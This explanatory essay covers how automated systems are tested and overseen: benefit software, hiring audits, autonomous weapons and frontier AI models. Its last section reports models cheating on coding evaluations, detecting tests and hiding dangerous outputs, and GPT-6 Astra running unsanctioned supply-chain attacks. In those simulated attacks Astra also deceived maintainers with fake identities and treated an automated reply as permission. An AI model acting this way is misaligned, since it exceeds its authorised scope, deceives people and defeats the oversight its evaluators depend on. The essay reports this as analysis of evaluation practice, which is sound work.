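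Developers of most of these systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves. Some biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, need an outside assessor unless the developer has fully applied recognised technical standards. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027, partly because the standards were not ready.

The American memo and the EU Act share a gap that matters more than the delay. Both cover artificial intelligence but exclude software that only follows rules written entirely by people. Dividing a year's income by 26 is such a rule. Horizon was an accounting program, and Michigan's system seems to have relied largely on fixed rules too. All three systems might therefore have fallen outside both the memo and the Act, although they harmed more people than most machine-learning software has. The Canadian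 directive is better in this respect because it covers any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement.

### New York's hiring audits

New York City requires an independent audit, but of only one thing. Since July 2023, employers who use software to screen applicants must have had it audited for bias within the past year, publish a summary, and tell candidates about the software. For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, the auditor calculates

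impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most often selected group

If the software selects 20% of men and 14% of women, the ratio for women is 0.70. Federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, but the city sets no limit, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the software.

The audit also doesn't measure whether the software picks good employees. A program that chose applicants at random would have ratios close to 1 and excellent audit results. The law doesn't cover age or disability either.

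Few employers seem to have published anything. Researchers from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and the research institute Data & Society checked 391 employers' websites in early 2024 and found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which applies only if the software replaces human judgement or heavily influences it. Employers decide for themselves whether theirs does, so one with a bad audit result can conclude that the law doesn't apply and publish nothing. Outsiders can't distinguish that employer from one the law really doesn't cover.

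The city's enforcement relied mainly on complaints, and applicants seldom know that software has rejected them. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. The department had found one possible violation among 32 companies, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies.

### Who decides in practice

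Under most of these rules, the agency or company that wants the software also decides whether it has passed. That organisation knows the work best, but it often has money at stake. Michigan's penalties went into a fund that grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to the Small Business Association of Michigan's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*. The rising total would have looked like success to anyone who assumed the findings were correct, and the agency had little reason to question it. The growth doesn't show that officials wanted false findings.

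Political aims can also shape software before anyone tests it. Michigan introduced MiDAS two years after restricting eligibility for benefits, and the share of unemployed people who qualified fell from 40% to 27% by 2019. Steve Gray, who exposed the system's faults as an advocate for claimants and later ran the agency, told Bridge Michigan that the low rate "was baked into the system". Testing the software against the agency's own goals would not have revealed the low rate as a fault.

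Suppliers often control the code and the error records. Fujitsu knew of faults in Horizon that the courts did not hear about. Buyers can require in the contract that they get access to the code, the logs and a list of known errors before they accept the system. An agency that signs without these terms can still test the software from outside, but it will have trouble explaining a wrong decision to the person affected.

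An outside auditor can help only if someone defines the question well and acts on the answer. New York's auditors answer a narrow question, and the city rarely checks whether the audits are done. Canada's peer reviewers have a broader task, but they advise the agency that wants the system and cannot stop the agency from using it.

Courts can stop a system, and they don't depend on the money it saves. They ended Robodebt and established what was wrong with Horizon. But they act only when someone sues or appeals, and most of the people Michigan accused never did. Courts are also slow. Postmasters waited 20 years for the ruling on Horizon, and the police investigation is slower still. By spring 2026, officers had interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest and hoped to send files to prosecutors by early 2028, according to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post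 Office criminal investigation*.

Delay also means that evidence is lost. Before Horizon, some Post Office branches used a program called Capture, and specialist investigators concluded in 2024 that it had probably caused shortfalls too. Flinders reports in *UK government risks ‘perpetuating’ Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals* that Capture users have had to appeal individually, although few can have kept their records for over 25 years. The first case to reach the Court of Appeal is that of Patricia Owen, who was convicted in 1998 of stealing £6,000. She died in 2003, and in March 2026 the Post Office was opposing her appeal.

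## What testing comes before a weapon selects its own targets?

Armed forces usually approve their own weapons, much as benefit agencies approve their own software, but with less evidence. Testers can run benefit software on old files, but they can't rerun an old battle to test a weapon, and in a real battle the enemy will be trying to make the weapon fail.

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an *autonomous weapon system* as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A *semi-autonomous* weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator who sends a missile at a particular formation of tanks has selected the target, but a missile sent to find and attack any tank of a certain model selects its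 own.

The person who activates an autonomous weapon may therefore not know exactly what it will strike, when or where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out. Testers have to show that the weapon will attack what its commander intends anywhere in the area it is free to search. The directive calls an attack on anything else an *unintended engagement*, a term that also covers harm to civilians beyond what the law of war allows. The directive's definition of failure includes jamming and decoys as well as software bugs and operator mistakes, so a weapon that falls for a decoy has failed, even though a carmaker might blame a crash on a vandal who altered a road sign.

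### A failure rate the enemy can change

Suppose a weapon meets situation *x* with probability *p*(*x*), and in that situation attacks the wrong thing with probability *f*(*x*). Its overall failure rate is

*F* = Σ *p*(*x*) *f*(*x*)

where the sum covers every situation it might meet. Road testing can estimate *F* because next month's traffic in a city will be much like this month's. In war the enemy controls much of *p*(*x*). Suppose a weapon makes no mistakes except with one kind of decoy, which always fools it and which turned up in 1 of every 1,000 trials. The tester correctly reports a failure rate of 0.1%. If the enemy then puts that decoy in half the places the weapon searches, it fails half the time.

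Importance sampling can't fix this because it requires the real probability of each event, which isn't settled here. In 1985, the computer scientist David Parnas argued against missile-defence software partly because of uncertainty about the enemy.

A tester can instead look for the situations where *f*(*x*) is highest by having a team play the enemy and try to fool the weapon. This finds weaknesses that engineers can fix, but it covers only the tricks the team thinks of and doesn't give a failure rate. Enemies fool human soldiers too, but a thousand copies of the same software share the same weakness until somebody corrects it.

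Realistic trials are also few, since a live shot is expensive and often destroys the weapon. Twenty trials without a mistake rule out only failure rates above about 14%, at 95% confidence. The results are usually secret, with good reason, since an enemy who read them would know which situations to create to make the weapon fail. But the secrecy means outsiders cannot check the work. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon would not discuss any particular weapon when asked about reviews under the directive.

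### The Patriot missiles of 2003

The best-known failures of an automated weapon happened during the invasion of Iraq. The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose computer tracks objects on radar, classifies them and can fire by itself. On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew. On 2 April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot. Between these two incidents, an American F-16 pilot's instruments warned him that a radar had locked on to him. He fired at the radar and hit it, but it belonged to a Patriot.

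The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. According to the British inquiry, the aircraft did not reply to the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft, probably because of a fault on board. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. The inquiry found that the computer's criteria for this type of missile were too broad, because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. It also found that the crew's training had concentrated on generic threats and had not taught them to recognise false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

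So a person did approve that shot. In the second case, the computer misidentified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. By later accounts, an officer ordered the launchers readied as a precaution, without realising that the system was in automatic mode and would fire at once.

In a 2005 report on the Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted that the system ran largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach made sense against a heavy missile attack, but Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi missiles in a war with about 41,000 coalition flights. If the computer mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would report about four false missiles if every flight passed a Patriot, and fewer in practice because not all did. Testers would need about 30,000 friendly flights without a mistake to show that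 the error rate was below one in 10,000, and no test range could arrange that many.

Some of the problems were already known without further testing. The board said that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft had performed poorly in many training exercises, and it was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It recommended giving operators more control, which would have helped only if the Army had also trained them to doubt what the screen showed.

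### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued the first version of the directive in 2012 and the current one in January 2023. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* stresses that the 2012 version never required a "human in the loop". Both versions require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

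Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. If the weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must break off or get input from the operator. When the software changes, testers must check that the critical safety features still work. A change in how the weapon moves between states, for example from searching to attacking, may require testing the whole system again.

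Weapons that use AI must also be quick to reprogram with new data. This is sensible against an enemy who adapts, but every update makes the earlier tests less informative, as it does with self-driving cars.

The directive requires developers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, but it doesn't give a maximum failure rate. It lists setting minimum thresholds for risk and reliability as one of the department's research priorities, which suggests that the department had none in 2023.

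Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before *fielding*, when the weapon enters operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The research chief joins them for the first and the acquisition chief for the second.

| What they check | Before development | Before fielding |
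|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows for it | Demonstrations have shown that trained operators can exercise it |
| Testing | There are plans for realistic tests, including enemy action | The tests have assessed the weapon in such conditions and shown that engineers can correct it quickly |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | The safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in conditions and use |
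| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished a full review |

A modified weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, targets, missions or surroundings differ substantially from what the officials approved.

#### Exemptions and waivers

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior reviews, and so are weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment. The other exemptions are for weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or drones against objects such as missiles, as long as an operator supervises them and can stop them. The directive does not cover cyber weapons or mines.

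A Patriot battery protecting a base from missiles seems to fit the exemption for defensive weapons. The argument for exempting it is that missiles arrive too fast for a person to approve every shot, and the target is normally a machine. But such a weapon can also kill people nobody meant to attack, as the Patriot has. Exempt weapons must still go through the directive's testing, but the three officials don't ask about the results.

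The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping this waiver and for leaving key terms ambiguous. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, Congress has since required the Pentagon to tell the congressional defence committees about any waiver within 30 days, including the reasons for it and how long it will last.

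It is hard to say how much effect the reviews have had. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that no weapon had yet been required to go through a review. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed one, or any such weapon had received a waiver.

#### The 2026 revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by late November. A yearly review could help, because the software changes much more often than once a decade. The memorandum also calls for a test range and standard test methods for military AI, but its main purpose is to speed up adoption. A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary in a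 letter how he would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing.

The revision may also have to settle what counts as an autonomous weapon. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) recommends updating the existing definitions but keeping their structure. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends a definition that covers the whole chain of software leading to an attack. That would close a gap, because software that proposes targets for an officer to approve counts as semi-autonomous at most and so avoids the senior reviews, even if the officer has no more time to think than the Patriot crew had.

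Pentagon officials say that a person is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. But the department's targeting doctrine, which it revised in April without an announcement, says future wars may require "completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

### A smaller testing office

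Congress created the Pentagon's independent Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it doubted that the armed services would judge their own weapons strictly. The services still run most of the trials, but the director's office approves the test plans for major weapons and gives its own opinion of the results. Directive 3000.09 also makes the office responsible for realistic test standards for autonomous weapons and for deciding how much retesting they need after changes.

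In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and end its contractor support. He said that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cut would save about $300 million a year. But a second opinion requires some duplication, as the 737 MAX showed. The trials can go on as before, but fewer people outside the services will read the results.

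The command responsible for fielding autonomous weapons may also come to test them. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth ordered work towards a new military command for autonomous warfare. A Senate bill would create a similar command and let it run its own operational tests, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The bill is not yet law. Specialists working together might well design better tests than the services do now, but the same commander would be responsible both for getting the weapons into use and for identifying their faults.

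### Why lawyers need test results

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires each party to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. Most countries have joined the treaty, but far fewer are known to run regular reviews. Those that do include Australia, Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The United States never ratified the treaty but has reviewed its weapons since 1974. Article 36 doesn't require a state to share the result with anyone.

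The law forbids weapons that cannot be aimed at a military target. For an artillery shell, a lawyer needs to know how widely the shells scatter, which changes little from one battlefield to another. For an autonomous weapon, the lawyer needs to know how often it confuses civilian objects with military ones, and where. Suppose it identifies tanks correctly 99% of the time in open desert but only 80% in towns. A lawyer could approve it for the desert only, but wouldn't see the need for that limit if the testers reported a single average. In the American procedure, the first legal review comes before development, when the weapon has no test results.

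Even with good data, a review in advance can only establish what the weapon tends to do. Somebody still has to judge the particular attack, because an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and that depends on what is happening at the time.

The Pentagon is trying to speed up some of these reviews. Under an October 2026 memorandum on counter-drone weapons, lawyers will generally have 10 days after receiving the necessary information, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Officials may reuse test data from comparable cases and must treat delay as an operational risk. An official who refuses a request must explain why in writing to a joint task force. Drones are a pressing threat, and repeating an identical review is wasteful.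 But officials will tend to approve doubtful cases if refusing takes more effort than approving.

### A supplier that refused

In early 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised the question of reliability in a dispute with the Pentagon. The Pentagon had adopted a policy that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic refused to remove contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls "unprecedented coercive actions". It declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

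In a public statement that February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected to the weapons, saying that the best current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without people and that the necessary safeguards did not exist yet. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and said the company had offered to help make the models more reliable. He objected to surveillance because he considered it incompatible with democratic values, which better software would not change.

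Test results could in principle have resolved the objection to weapons, but the public argument was about contract terms and who should control the use of the models. The government has a serious point about control, because commanders answer to elected leaders for how they use force and a supplier doesn't. But the Pentagon's own rules require evidence that a weapon is reliable before it is fielded.

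The June memorandum largely favors the Pentagon's position. It requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block or disable an AI system the military depends on. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) interprets it as an order to end contracts with companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. A developer that doubts its model is ready can still decline to sell it, but has little say once it has sold the model.

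### Can testing be enough?

Governments that oppose a new treaty argue that the law of war already covers autonomous weapons and that each state can test and review its own. A state does know its weapons best, and it can't show its enemies the results. But other countries, including those whose civilians live where the weapons will be used, have to take the reviews on trust.

In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three organisations called for a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others, with negotiations to finish within a year. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposes banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restricting the rest.

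The Red Cross calls a weapon unpredictable if people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain its effects. A weapon with a low failure rate can still be unpredictable in this sense. Suppose two weapons each attack the wrong object 2% of the time. One does so because a mechanical part sometimes sticks at random. The other runs learned software that fails in certain surroundings, and nobody knows which. Both have the same *F*, but only the second would be unpredictable, because its users can't tell when to keep it switched off. To meet the Red Cross's standard, a developer would have to know where *f*(*x*) is high. This requirement suits war better than an average failure rate does, but negotiators would still have to decide how much knowledge is sufficient, and each state would probably judge its own weapons.

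No test result could lift the proposed ban on targeting people, which rests partly on arguments about human dignity and responsibility.

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that covers mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. In October 2026, 163 states backed a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument. A five-day review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Most countries wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop".

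Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts now has two years to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that Russian objections had blocked the stronger mandate after an all-night session. The new mandate also requires consensus, so any of the 128 parties could block a binding text again in 2028.

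## Who tests general-purpose AI models before release, and who can stop one?

A general-purpose AI model has no specific purpose that testers can start from, unlike a weapon that picks its own targets. Depending on what somebody types, the same model may draft a contract, repair a program, answer a patient's question or break into a computer network. Examples include Anthropic's Claude models and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released in September 2026.

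General-purpose models lack the fixed task and known operating conditions that testers of cars and benefit software rely on. Amsterdam could count Smart Check's wrong flags because the software had a single task, but a model with no fixed task has no single failure rate. Nobody can list its operating conditions either, because nobody knows before release what millions of users will ask. The developer may also put the model to new uses after release. On 29 September, less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI (2026) added a section on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, to the model's safety report.

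Most uses also have no human benchmark. Police records show how often human drivers crash, but no similar records show how often human security testers hired to examine one company's system attack another's.

Testers therefore choose particular harms to test for, rather than trying to show that a model is safe in general. They measure what the model can do, what it tends to do, and how well its safeguards hold.

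### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

A test of *dangerous capability* measures what a model can do without restrictions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, spent five months building one called Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its completed runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

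Twelve successes in 12 runs rule out a success rate below about 78%, at 95% confidence. But all 12 runs were on one network, so they don't show how many real companies the model could break into. The conditions also helped the models, because AISI had switched off their safeguards and no security team was watching the network. A setup error also gave them more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though no passwords, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

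A model that succeeds once in a capability test can do the task, at least under the test's conditions. Failure is much weaker evidence that a model can't do the task, because the tester may have given it poor tools or too little time. AISI therefore treats its results as a minimum for what the Astra models can do.

A test of *behaviour* measures what a model does when it could do otherwise. Before Astra's release, AISI gave it a hacking exercise and watched whether it would attack targets outside the exercise. It was looking for *supply-chain attacks*, in which the attacker slips malicious code into software that other people download and trust. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the results:

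| Model | Runs with a completed supply-chain attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

In some runs, Astra invented identities to deceive the developers of the target software, and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets.

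AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that other language models simulated the whole scenario, including the targets, so no real system was at risk. AISI had also turned off Astra's *classifiers*, separate programs that detect and block hacking, to see what the model would attempt without them.

Another simulation ranked the models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 serious breaches by Astra in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 by Sol. In one breach, Astra extracted a password-like credential and used it to read workplace messages. Both rankings can be correct because the situations differed. AISI had modelled its scenario on recent incidents in which AI systems went beyond their instructions. As in importance sampling, AISI made a dangerous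 situation common, but nobody knows how common it is in real use, so the 29.2% can't be weighted to give a rate for ordinary users.

A test of *safeguards* measures how hard it is to get past protections such as the classifiers. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required export licences for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models after researchers found ways around their guardrails, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). Even a safeguard that stops 99% of attempts to misuse a model can fail against repeated attempts. By the same formula as for failure-free running, an attacker who makes 299 independent attempts has a 95% chance of getting through at least once, and software can make that many quickly.

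### When the model cheats

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, summarises a model's ability as a *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR set GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

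METR then fits a curve to the results. If *P* is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person *t* hours, the curve has the form

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

where *h* is the time horizon and *b* describes how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *P* is one half.

Sol often broke the rules or exploited loopholes instead of doing the task. In its report on the model, METR (2026) puts the detected cheating rate above that of any public model it had tested with the same software. The result depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts, according to R&D World:

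| How METR counts a cheating attempt | Sol's time horizon |
|---|---|
| As a failure, which is METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) |
| As a success | More than 270 hours |

METR regards none of these figures as a robust measurement. Part of the spread comes from the shape of the curve. If *b* were 0.6, a value chosen only for illustration, a model with a horizon of 11.3 hours would complete 55% of eight-hour tasks, and one with a horizon of 270 hours would complete 89%. A moderate difference in success on the longest tasks therefore produces a 24-fold difference in the horizon. The higher figure also describes tasks far longer than any METR set, much as the reliability growth models for aircraft software predicted bugs that nobody had time to find.

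The right scoring rule also depends on the purpose of the test. An employer who wants a program written properly should count cheating as failure. Someone worried about hacking might count it as a sign of skill, because hacking involves finding ways around rules.

### When the model recognises the test

Unlike a car's brakes on a test track, a language model may detect signs that a situation is artificial and behave differently as a result. *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests* (Mills, 2026) cites research by OpenAI, Anthropic and the testing organisation Apollo Research in which models detected evaluations and suppressed dangerous outputs during them.

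The effect on a passing result can be calculated. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *f* of real situations, but recognises a share *r* of tests and always behaves well in those. The tester then sees misbehaviour at the rate

(1 − *r*) × *f*

A run of 299 tests without misbehaviour would normally show that *f* is below about 1%. If the model recognises 90% of the tests, the run shows only that *f* is below about 10%. If it recognises 99%, the model could plausibly pass all 299 and still misbehave almost every time it isn't being tested. Running more tests of the same kind helps only if the tester knows *r*.

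One way to estimate *r* is to read the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This works only if the model writes down its suspicions. OpenAI reported in its safety disclosures that Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than GPT-5.6's, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*.

A bad result can also be misleading if the model recognizes that it is being tested. Astra may have attacked in AISI's simulation because it had worked out that the targets weren't real. AISI calls this awareness the main limitation of its results. After reading the transcripts and looking at earlier incidents, it still thinks Astra could attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

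In 2026, some tests, including some at AISI, also reached real outside systems, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.

### The developer decides first

OpenAI did not need anyone's permission to release Astra. It applied its own rules, the Preparedness Framework, which define levels of dangerous capability. A model reaches the Critical level for hacking if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected system when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model at this level.

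Although Astra reached Critical, OpenAI put it on sale on 3 September after strengthening its protections and judging them sufficient. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI limited the full hacking capabilities to a small group of testers.

OpenAI then held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to press reports, the model did not reliably stay within its limits in the company's internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* connects the decision to doubts about whether existing protections would be enough for later models. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November.

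Shelving a finished product is expensive, so the decision is good evidence that a developer will sometimes act on its own bad results. But AISI had also found Astra exceeding its limits before release, and OpenAI sold it with the classifiers on. OpenAI had not published an acceptance criterion in advance, so outsiders can't tell how bad a result has to be to stop a release, or why one model passed and the other didn't.

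Developers also have strong reasons to release models. Anthropic joined the Nasdaq stock exchange in November. Less than two weeks later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would postpone training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and safety. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) quotes him as denying that any incident had caused the delay. The delay was voluntary, and Anthropic could end it whenever it chose.

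### What outside testers may see

AISI is part of the British science ministry, but it is a research organisation and cannot block a release. It depends on developers to give it models early. They can give it more access than ordinary customers get. OpenAI, for example, let it test Astra with the classifiers off.

The public learns the results later. AISI published its findings on Astra's supply-chain attacks 25 days after Astra went on sale, and its Zero Energy results about two weeks after the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that AISI had given the Zero Energy results to the prime minister beforehand. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the product has stricter safeguards. That is a fair point, and it means the tested version differed from the product, as HMRC's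 pilot differed from its rollout.

Private testers can also get good access, but with conditions. For its work on Sol, METR got the final model, a second version without the usual safeguards, and the model's raw chain of thought. In exchange for sensitive information, METR agreed to let OpenAI's communications and legal staff review and approve what it published. METR disclosed this, and the published text is not flattering to OpenAI, but readers can't know what the company would have refused to approve.

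In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary testing. Developers may give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before they share them with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk, the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance of new models. In late July it was still unclear what counted as a frontier model, how the review would work and whether it was truly voluntary, according to *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026). The White House finished the framework by its deadline in early August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a set of cybersecurity assessments that developers can decline.

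It was reasonable to doubt that the testing was voluntary. The export licences for Anthropic's models came in the same month as the order that disclaimed licensing. Export controls limit who can have a model abroad and don't prevent Americans from using it, but a company that sells worldwide may not want to annoy the department that issues the licences.

On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors but has no legal force. Amodei welcomed it but argued that one company breaking its promises could endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

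New York has started a testing programme at Binghamton University, with more than 80 scientists. According to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, the researchers can study only what companies disclose publicly, so they can't test a model before release. They may still find faults that the developer missed, and the developer has no say over what they publish.

### Laws in force

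From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents within 72 hours. California has required similar publications and reports since January 2026, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*. The Illinois auditors will check whether developers comply with the law, so a good result, as with New York's hiring audits, won't show that the product itself is good.

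The EU goes further. Its AI Act has rules for general-purpose models that are separate from those for high-risk uses such as benefit decisions. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful models have had to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to reduce serious risks. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office can get access to a model's source code and its *weights*, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, but a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to release one.

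The table shows the position in December 2026, with one American bill for comparison.

| Who | What they may examine before release | Can they stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Everything | Yes |
| AISI in Britain | Models that developers choose to share | No |
| US agencies under the June order | Models that developers choose to share | No |
| New York's testing centre | Nothing that isn't public | No |
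| European Commission | Documents and, if necessary, code and weights | It gives no prior approval, but can order a withdrawal |
| US National Security Agency, if the bill passes | The model, its training, its safety tests and the release plans | Yes, within a time limit |

### Proposals for a power to refuse

The bill is the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to their most powerful models before release, and again after any substantial change. The agency would have 30 days, with one possible extension of 30 more, to check whether a model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. If the agency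 missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

This default protects developers from an agency that never answers, but it also means that models are approved when the agency has too few staff to review them. A new medicine, by contrast, stays off the market until the regulator decides. AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy, so an agency with at most 60 days must have its tests ready before the model arrives. If models improve as fast as the Astra line did, those tests will soon be too easy.

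The review would also focus on capability. AISI's September result concerned how Astra used its skills, and a test for dangerous skills could miss that.

Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace the government. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would rely on such testers, with the Commerce Department licensing independent organisations to assess developers. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the bill would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary would need strong evidence to use this emergency power, whereas under the NSA bill the developer has to wait while the agency looks for evidence.

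None of these bills was law at the start of December. The original FRONTIER Act would also have replaced state safety laws such as California's (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan is now rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive, but Obernolte has not agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take over in January. Many promised action on AI, but Trump can veto what they pass, and he has dismissed calls for stricter rules.

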